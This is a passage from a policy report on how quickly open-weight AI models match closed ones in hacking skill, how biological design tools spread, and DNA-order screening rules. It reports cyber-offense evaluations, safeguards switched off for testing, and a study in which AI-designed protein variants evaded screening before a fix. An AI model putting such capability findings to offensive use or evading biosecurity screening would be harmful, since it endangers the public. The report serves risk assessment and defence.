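AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines that takes 32 steps to compromise. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which the American company Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence, because it used few such networks and could not tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven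 months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but do little if it lacks a skill the attack requires.

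Later in July the British and American testing institutes examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, about a week before the company was due to publish the model's weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker chooses on the target machine. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of 41 samples, while the most capable models averaged 20 of 41.

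Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot launched it on 23 October and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June under tight restrictions. The same month, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold that model from foreign nationals.

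In *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Martin (2026) reports how the two models performed when attacking new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. On a small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither compromised the hardest network, Zero Energy. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42, and AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. Kimi refused none of the tasks.

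Ten runs are too few to rank the models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The networks also had no human defenders, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company. But they suggest that a capability under tight control in June was available for anyone to download five months later. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held since July, while the best open-weight models have become more capable.

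### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers have produced shorter and longer estimates. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a page on a personal website, uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 separate benchmarks. For each one, it measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score to when an open model does.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag in months |
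|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Mid-2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 2–3.5 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4–7 |
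| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Programming, research and office tasks | 4.8–6 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking index | 6–7 |

Much of the measured spread depends on whether developers can see the test questions. If a benchmark is public, its questions may enter the training data, or developers may train their models on similar ones. In his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones because they want to appear close behind. He still considers their models genuinely strong.

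The private benchmarks also have faults, some of which exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this may have raised its models' scores. The true lag on unfamiliar work is therefore probably longer than the public figures but may be shorter than eight to ten months.

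Researchers also disagree about whether open models' lag is shrinking. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues find that it halves with each new kind of model. In early 2026, Interconnects estimated that it was holding steady at about six months.

Part of the disagreement comes from how long DeepSeek, a Chinese company, took to match OpenAI's o1-preview. Released in September 2024, o1-preview was the first prominent model to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1 4.3 months later, in January 2025, and it passed o1-preview's scores on several benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues instead required an open model to match o1-preview's combined score, which DeepSeek did not do until it updated R1 in May, 8.5 months after o1-preview. The lag of about five or six months in 2026 looks like an increase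 from 4.3 months but a decrease from 8.5. In either case, three generations of models are too few to establish a pattern of halving.

A model that trails the frontier can lag further in dangerous skills than in general ones. Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in October. Yet GPT-6 Astra has compromised Zero Energy, a simulated network that Kimi failed to compromise. A regulator who followed only the index would have concluded that the lag was gone.

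All of these figures compare today's open models with the closed models of some months ago, but a regulator wants to know when open models will match today's closed ones. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would repeat the large jump in hacking skill that closed models had made that April. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

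An open-weight model can also be dangerous while it still lags behind closed models. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Closed models may do this better, but attacks built with GLM-5.3 could still harm people whose browsers have not yet updated.

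### Models that outsiders cannot test

Epoch AI notes that leading developers leave some models unreleased for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimates probably understate the gap between open models and the best existing models. AISI likewise notes that Mythos 5, the model in its December comparison, is not Anthropic's most capable.

There is some evidence that this hidden part of the gap is growing. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable, the version for general use. This wait was shorter in days, but models now improve faster. Leading developers released a model every 213 days on average in GPT-4's time and every 51 days in the most recent period. GPT-4's delay therefore equaled about one average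 interval between releases, and Fable's equaled about two.

That comparison rests on two models and one guessed date, but recent restrictions suggest the same thing. In December 2026, after AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some encryption now in use, Anthropic said it would block all customers from using its Claude models to work on breaking encryption. The company's models can now do more on that task than the public can use them for. Outsiders cannot measure this gap directly without the companies' cooperation.

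### How capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why open models can keep catching up without ever overtaking the leaders. Better chips and training methods reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and efficiency then doubles. A developer with $50 million can now afford the same model, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The richest developers also gain new capabilities, because $100 million is now enough to train a model that would previously have cost $200 million. They call this the performance effect.

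Their argument implies that governments can learn about a dangerous capability from a few companies before it spreads, because large developers will usually discover it first. Governments will get this warning only if those companies look for such capabilities and report them.

Epoch AI's data are consistent with the access effect. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, has an index value of 148.2, close to GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about an eleventh of the computing used for GPT-5. Falling computing requirements alone are unlikely to have closed the gap in under six months. Even if the computing needed for a given level of performance fell sixfold every year, a developer with an eleventh of the computing would need about 16 months to catch up. Some of the difference may come from error, since Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and some from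 benchmarks that overrate open models. Copying probably explains much of the rest.

Developers copy methods as well as models. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance and releases a product, and its rivals work out what it did and reproduce it. By mid-2024, every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models use more computing for each answer, the approach behind o1-preview. Rivals also learn from a successful product which approach is worth funding, even if its maker publishes nothing.

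Developers can also train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. This passes on only the skills that appear in those answers. The Decoder, a news site, suggests that this may explain Kimi K3's poor results on ExploitBench. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. AISI had switched off such safeguards when it tested the American models, so its tests revealed skills that a distilled model could hardly have copied.

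If that explanation is right, filters on closed models slow the spread of dangerous skills as well as blocking individual attackers. The delay may be short, though, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on the simulated networks only months after Kimi K3 failed. The tests were different, so nobody can say how much Moonshot's model improved, or whether the company found another way to teach it these skills.

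The last step is publishing the weights, which can come soon after launch. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to release the weights on 4 November. During those 12 days, the company could still have changed or withdrawn the model for everyone.

Even then, few people can run such a model at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, which need about 3 terabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most users therefore rely on hosting companies, which a government can regulate. Smaller models eventually remove that dependence. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. Open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, which leaves roughly five to eight months in which rules for hosting companies could cover most users, though not a government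 or criminal group with its own servers.

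## How do biological design tools spread, and where can rules still act?

Rules for hosting companies would do little to control biological design tools, because most of these tools are small enough for a laboratory to run on its own computers. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released after September 2024, and most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. A model with a billion parameters fits on an ordinary laptop, while the language model Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 3,000 times as much memory.

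### What the tools do

A protein's shape largely determines what it does in a cell. Determining that shape in the laboratory can take months or years, but AlphaFold can often predict it in minutes. The user of a protein design tool specifies a target, such as a site on a virus where an antibody should attach, and the tool proposes sequences likely to fold into a protein that binds there.

About half of the models in Epoch AI's database design proteins or small molecules such as drugs. Another 13% help modify genes or design genomes. A smaller group predicts properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads or whether it resists a drug. Health agencies can use such predictions to spot a dangerous variant early, but RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* warns that malicious users could use similar tools to make pathogens that evade the immune system.

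A biological design tool is useful mainly to people who can choose a sensible target, judge the proposed sequences and test them in a laboratory, whereas anyone who can type a question can use a chatbot. Few people can do all three, and many of them work in the field that produces the tools. A new tool can therefore reach most of its likely users soon after publication, even if it has few users overall.

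### Small teams and open publication

Universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, whereas a few large companies dominate frontier AI. Companies play a much larger role in the 72 biological models that Epoch AI classes as notable, for example because other scientists cite them often or a prominent group made them. A regulator could therefore find the makers of many leading tools in a few organizations, but not the makers of the rest. Pharmaceutical companies also build models for their own use, and outsiders know little about these.

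Training a biological model is cheap by the standards of frontier AI. Among models whose developers reported enough to estimate training compute, the total ranged from about 10^17 operations, roughly a day on a single chip, to 10^24, which costs millions of dollars. The largest biological training runs are still about a hundred times smaller than those for frontier models. A threshold of 10^25 operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would miss every biology-specific model with a known estimate.

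More computing might not help these developers much anyway. Villalobos and Atanasov (2025) found in *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* that biological models scaled up rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and that development then slowed markedly. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data now limit progress more than computing does. Much of the data is public, and the most common source is the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of protein structures that biologists have contributed to for decades.

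Biologists also tend to publish what they build so that others can check and cite it. About 58% of the models come with open code for running them, 46% with open training data and 23% with open weights. Developers offer only 3.8% solely through a programming interface, where they could see who uses the model and block users. Even without open weights, a small model with open code and data may be cheap to retrain.

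Developers also build new models from published ones. About a fifth of the models in the database are modified versions of an earlier model, and 58 of them derive from ESM-2, a family of protein models that Meta published in 2022. If a regulator found a fault in ESM-2, correcting the original would not correct the models already built from it.

### From AlphaFold 3 to its open reproductions

AlphaFold 3 is a good test of how long a developer can keep such a tool to itself. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, described the model in Nature on 8 May 2024. It could predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which made it much more useful for drug design than AlphaFold 2. Google DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2's code in 2021, but for AlphaFold 3 it offered only a website, limited to ten predictions a day and a short list of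 small molecules. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and the company promised to release the code for academic use within six months.

Other teams were already rebuilding the model. The Nature paper described the method in detail, and the main training data came from the Protein Data Bank. On 9 September, the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, which placed a small molecule correctly on its protein in 77% of cases in a standard benchmark, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Chai Discovery at first allowed only non-commercial use of the downloadable model. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code on 11 November and gave the weights to academics who applied for them. Six days later, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published Boltz-1, with its weights and training code, for anyone to use for any purpose.

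The restriction therefore lasted four months if Chai-1 counts as an open reproduction, and just over six if only a model with no conditions attached counts. This is close to the lag between frontier AI models and open-weight ones, although the teams here were much smaller and had far less money.

Google DeepMind had commercial reasons to restrict the model, since Isomorphic Labs uses it in its own work, and few people think predicting a protein's shape is dangerous in itself. The case therefore shows how fast a capability can spread, but it isn't an example of a dangerous one escaping. Reproducing the model would have taken longer if the company had described the method vaguely or trained the model on private data. A developer worried about misuse could do both, but then other scientists couldn't check the paper.

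By 2026 the open tools had moved beyond copying. The Boltz team's next model, Boltz-2, published in June 2025, also predicts how tightly a small molecule binds to its target. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security nonprofit, reviewed the field in spring 2026 and described "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools, including further improvement in protein design.

The larger change may be in who can operate biological design tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, considers the risks when general-purpose AI agents run biological tools in increasingly automated workflows. An agent that can install a tool, prepare its input and interpret its output would make the tool useful to people who could not run it themselves. The slow spread of specialist skill would then limit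 the use of these tools less than it has so far.

### How many tools have safeguards

Few biological tools have safeguards. The earlier Epoch AI count of more than 360 models, which Villalobos and Atanasov describe, found that about 3% had any. The larger survey found 3.2%.

For the larger survey, Epoch AI searched three databases of scientific papers and found about 34,000 candidates. Language models discarded the irrelevant ones and extracted details from the rest. Researchers then reviewed the 72 notable models by hand, along with every entry that reported a safeguard. This review corrected false reports of safeguards but could miss safeguards that the language models failed to extract, so the true share may be slightly higher.

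More than half of the models with safeguards are general-purpose chatbots, because the survey includes frontier language models and 95% of those have safeguards. Only about 17 of the other models (1.4%) have any, and their developers mostly used extra training to make the model safer or removed dangerous sequences from its training data. Hardly any filtered users' requests or the model's outputs, as chatbot companies do. Such filters work only if developers run the model themselves.

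Some tools, such as one that designs enzymes for washing powder, hardly need safeguards, so a low share of tools with safeguards is not by itself alarming. The 2025 Global Risk Index, the subject of Zakaria's presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), comes closer to measuring the danger because it is based on what each tool could do. Researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced tools for the index and placed 13 (23%) in the group with the highest potential for misuse. Eight of those 13 were fully open.

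The two surveys measure different things, and neither establishes how much harm the tools could do. Epoch AI counted safeguards without testing whether they work. The index uses expert judgements of a small sample of tools that its makers chose because they were advanced, so the 23% doesn't apply to biological tools in general. Together, the surveys suggest that anyone can already download many of the tools that most need safeguards.

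Evo 2 is the best-known case of a safeguard built into training data. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released this 40-billion-parameter DNA model with open weights in February 2025. Its developers trained it on genomes from across the living world but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, so that it would perform poorly on them. Epoch AI notes that such an exclusion may not last once the weights are public, because others can train the model further.

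### What a design does not supply

The laboratory work that follows a design includes putting the DNA into cells, keeping the cells alive and testing whether the result works. Most of that takes equipment, supplies and practical skill that no file can provide.

Many designs also fail. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for a virus that infects only bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. This was a scientific first, but the researchers could identify the working designs only by building and testing them in a well-equipped laboratory.

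In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could supply the missing skill. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that medical researchers use to carry genes into cells.

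The study randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, and the other group of 77 could use the internet and leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual biological safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

Few people in either group completed the three core tasks: 4 of 77 with chatbots (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without (6.6%). The chatbot group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. Its members also got further on average, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The chatbots gave useful step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often proposed the wrong sequences and materials. Both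 groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Only nine people finished, so the trial could not measure the effect on completion precisely. Compared with people who had no chatbot, chatbot users could have been anywhere from about a quarter as likely to finish to 2.6 times as likely (95% confidence interval). When all five tasks were pooled, chatbots made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a very large benefit from those chatbots unlikely, but they are compatible with a moderate one. Frontier models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial is better evidence about the difficulty of laboratory work than about what today's models can teach.

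Hong and colleagues tested chatbots, not design tools. A design tool would not have helped a beginner keep cells alive, and someone with years of laboratory experience would not have needed a chatbot for that. The trial therefore provides little evidence about experienced people, who are the most likely to gain from a better design. The need for manual skill also may not last. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, write that automated laboratories and AI agents add to the risk.

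### Screening orders for DNA

Most laboratories order DNA online from specialised companies, which build it chemically and send it by post. DNA synthesis screening means checking these orders before filling them. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes two steps. The company first compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens. If it finds a match, it checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order, such as vaccine research.

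Every user of a dangerous design needs a new physical copy of the DNA, so a rule about DNA can affect designs that are already public and tools that nobody can recall. The rule can be useful even if nobody knows which software produced the sequence. Similarly, in the designer-drug trade, controls on factories could still have an effect years after a drug became popular.

The idea of screening DNA orders is older than biological design tools. In 2006 a journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that hadn't adequately checked the order. That year, an American advisory board on biosecurity drew attention to DNA orders as the point where digital information becomes physical. Large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed common standards, and the US health department issued guidance in 2010. Compliance remained voluntary for more than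 a decade, so a supplier that screened orders bore costs that its competitors could avoid.

Traditional screening looks for resemblance to things already on a list, a weakness it shares with laws that ban drugs one molecule at a time. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could exploit this weakness. The team, which included researchers at Microsoft and at DNA suppliers, used open tools to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins. They ran the sequences through four screening systems, without making any of the proteins, and thousands of variants got past the screening.

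The researchers kept the weakness confidential while they worked with the makers of the screening software to fix it. They published only after suppliers had begun using the updated software, much as security researchers wait to disclose a software flaw until there is a fix. According to GlobalSpec, the repaired systems detected 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. Nobody knows how many of the missed sequences would work as proteins, since they existed only as computer predictions.

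A late response worked here because only a few organisations make the software and their customers can install an update. The design tools had been public for years, and the fix did not require withdrawing them. But the 3% failure rate is for variants of proteins the researchers already knew to be dangerous. A scientist commenting for the Science Media Centre, a British press service, thought it would be much harder to predict which entirely new proteins might be harmful. Mehta and Hopkins likewise warn that AI could soon make list-based rules obsolete.

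One proposed addition is to mark AI designs at their source. Google DeepMind has built a trial system, SynthID Bio, that adds a hidden watermark to designed proteins without impairing their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes the purpose as giving DNA suppliers more confidence in what they are making. A watermark can reassure a supplier that a sequence came from a tool with safeguards, but someone who wants to avoid notice can use one of the many tools that don't add one.

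### What the law required by late 2026

In late 2026 no national law in the United States, the European Union or Britain required every supplier to screen its orders. The closest measure was an American rule on what recipients of federal grants may buy with them.

| Place | Measure | Whom it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | National policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and their suppliers | Issued; in full force from October 2027 |
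| US | Bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Private buyers and suppliers too | Before Congress |
| EU | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | All businesses selling or making synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| UK | Guidance, October 2024 | Users and suppliers | Voluntary |

The American rule began in April 2024, when OSTP, the White House science office, published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on President Joe Biden's instructions. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the timetable. From April 2025 suppliers were to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA. From October 2026 the minimum was to fall to 50, and suppliers were to look for harmful sequences beyond those of listed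 organisms.

President Donald Trump interrupted this schedule on 5 May 2025, when he ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and strengthen its enforcement. He also sought to extend screening to research without federal money, an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. It also sets the minimum at 50 nucleotides but takes full effect in October 2027, a year after the original framework was to reach the same standard.

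The new policy is stricter than the 2024 framework, which relied largely on suppliers to declare that they complied. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards for screening software, verify that the software meets them, and try to defeat it in tests. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders to the federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* adds that a researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and become ineligible for up to five years.

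The government is relying on conditions attached to federal funding, as NIH did after Asilomar, and this approach has the same gap. A laboratory that takes no federal money can still buy from any supplier. The policy says agencies should encourage screening of all orders, but NTI finds nothing in it that would make this happen. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

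Congress could close this gap. On 29 January 2026, senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the first bipartisan bill that would require private companies to screen. A second bill followed in the House of Representatives. In June the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies, signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Large suppliers already pay for screening, so they have a commercial interest in a law that would make their competitors pay for it too. Mehta and Hopkins support compulsory screening but caution that badly written rules could favour the largest firms.

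The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would go further than the American policy by requiring screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, whoever the customer is. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. The British government's guidance covers suppliers, buyers and makers of synthesis machines. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the guidance says suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and have customers update their details every 18 months. But a company that ignores the guidance faces no penalty comparable to the loss of American federal funding.

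### Suppliers and machines outside the rules

Screening is only as good as the least careful supplier a buyer can find. The consortium of suppliers includes some large Chinese firms, such as BGI, but neither China nor India has a national screening policy. An international technical standard for screening has existed since 2024, though *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it.

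American rules can influence some foreign suppliers because the United States is the largest market. Mehta and Hopkins put its share of global purchases at 30–40% and estimate that a domestic requirement could affect about half of all orders, since foreign companies would have to comply to sell there. That estimate is for a rule covering the whole US market, but the November policy applies only to federally funded buyers, so its effect abroad will probably be smaller.

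Advocates of wider screening do not expect to reach every supplier soon. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, aims to have more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want to keep would-be attackers from finding out which companies do not screen. This secrecy could make incomplete coverage more useful than the percentage suggests, because every attempt to buy would risk discovery. It would work less well against a patient attacker, and it makes progress harder for outsiders to measure.

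Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, could let buyers bypass suppliers. The November policy requires new machines for federally funded laboratories to run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper account of reporting by the journal Science, includes the main objection, from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, that many older machines are already in use and the policy doesn't apply to them. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the older machines back but doesn't require this.

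Car regulators were in the same position when their first standards covered only new cars. Old synthesisers will wear out too, and they are still much less common than cars were in 1968. The rule came late for some machines, but before laboratories had bought most of the ones they will eventually buy, provided the private buyers it leaves out don't become the main market.

Experts disagree more about how much to expect of screening than about whether it is worthwhile. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy as a start but thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum still leaves room for evasion. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts whether NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gronvall points out that biologists can alter an organism's DNA in many ways without ordering a new sequence. She therefore wants more spending on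 vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against an outbreak whatever its origin.

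## Does slow adoption by institutions rescue the phased model?

The best defence of the phased model is that hospitals, banks and government offices change much more slowly than AI models do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did, even if the models keep improving quickly. If they are right, regulators can learn from AI's early effects before the effects become large.

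*AI as Normal Technology* does not use "normal" to mean harmless or predictable. Its follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), points out that the harms of AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people predicted had not happened. The original paper leaves military AI out of its analysis.

### Four stages, each with its own brakes

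Narayanan and Kapoor use the economists' sequence of invention, innovation and diffusion, and split diffusion into early adoption and the later adaptation of organisations and laws. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, gives examples, measures and brakes for each stage:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into popular ideas |
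| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Products that are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms |

A benchmark score is therefore weak evidence about the later stages. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but answering exam questions isn't part of a lawyer's daily work. A legal filing is also much harder to grade than an exam, because good lawyers disagree about strategy.

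Products improve through use, and this takes time when mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and within hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice. Better software let them drive in more conditions, and the extra driving supplied data to improve the software again. But that took more than two decades, because safety limited how much companies could expand their driving in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other consequential work to resemble driving more than chess. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so each industry, and sometimes each firm, has to go through this process for itself.

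Their evidence on harmful errors comes from about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of abuse. Most of these systems use regression, a decades-old technique, with a few hand-picked variables. None uses transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

Complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected. This is a good reason for hospitals to be cautious, but weaker evidence that they are, since they used the tool with the fault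 still in it.

Whole organisations change most slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Paul David's history of electrification, in which electric power did little for measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. The large gains came when factory owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. They could learn how to do this only by experimenting, across many industries.

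In this account, regulation causes much of the delay in adoption. The US Food and Drug Administration already supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. The delay supports the phased model's timing but undermines its order, since hospitals adopt AI slowly partly because regulators wrote rules for medical devices before the AI existed. A government that relaxed those rules because adoption was slow would remove one cause of the delay.

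### ChatGPT's first hundred million users

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ChatGPT's growth is only an apparent counterexample, because "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people still have to find uses for it, learn its faults and change how they work.

Critics object to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than well-known apps did. They note that Facebook and Instagram were of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and Netflix charged for a small catalogue. ChatGPT's early total also included many people who were just curious, and a year later it had apparently grown only to 200 million.

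Adoption looks less dramatic in surveys that measure how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers had reached 20% of adults three years after the first mass-market model, but they cost far more to try, and their owners may have used them for longer. In 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included routine tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

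The point about depth has held up better than the point about the flattening curve. ChatGPT's user numbers later grew several times over, so the slowdown after its first months was temporary. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that instant deployment has removed the time users once had to adjust. People who went online in the 1990s had years of slow, expensive dial-up to learn what the internet was good for and how to use it safely. A new AI capability reaches every user at once, and they have to decide immediately whether to rely on it.

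### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most benefits and harms to arise when people put AI to use, so they want governments to regulate uses and build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their proposals include early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. They think these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. They also favour open models and a variety of regulators, but more cautiously, because these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

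"AI as Normal Technology" opposes what it calls nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on open-weight models. It argues that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, the cost keeps falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing law. Restriction would also concentrate the market, so one flaw in a popular model could affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And a government that relies on a barrier that later fails will be unprepared for the shock.

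Resilience means acting before the harm, whereas the phased model advises waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor consider slow regulation a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now. They think governments should use the time that slow adoption gives them to prepare and gather evidence. A review in the legal journal Jotwell adds that their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that today's AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

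### Much more code, slightly more software

Software development is a good test of the theory because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves a record at every step. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. Comparing developers within the same year would have been misleading because many apparent non-users were using AI privately.

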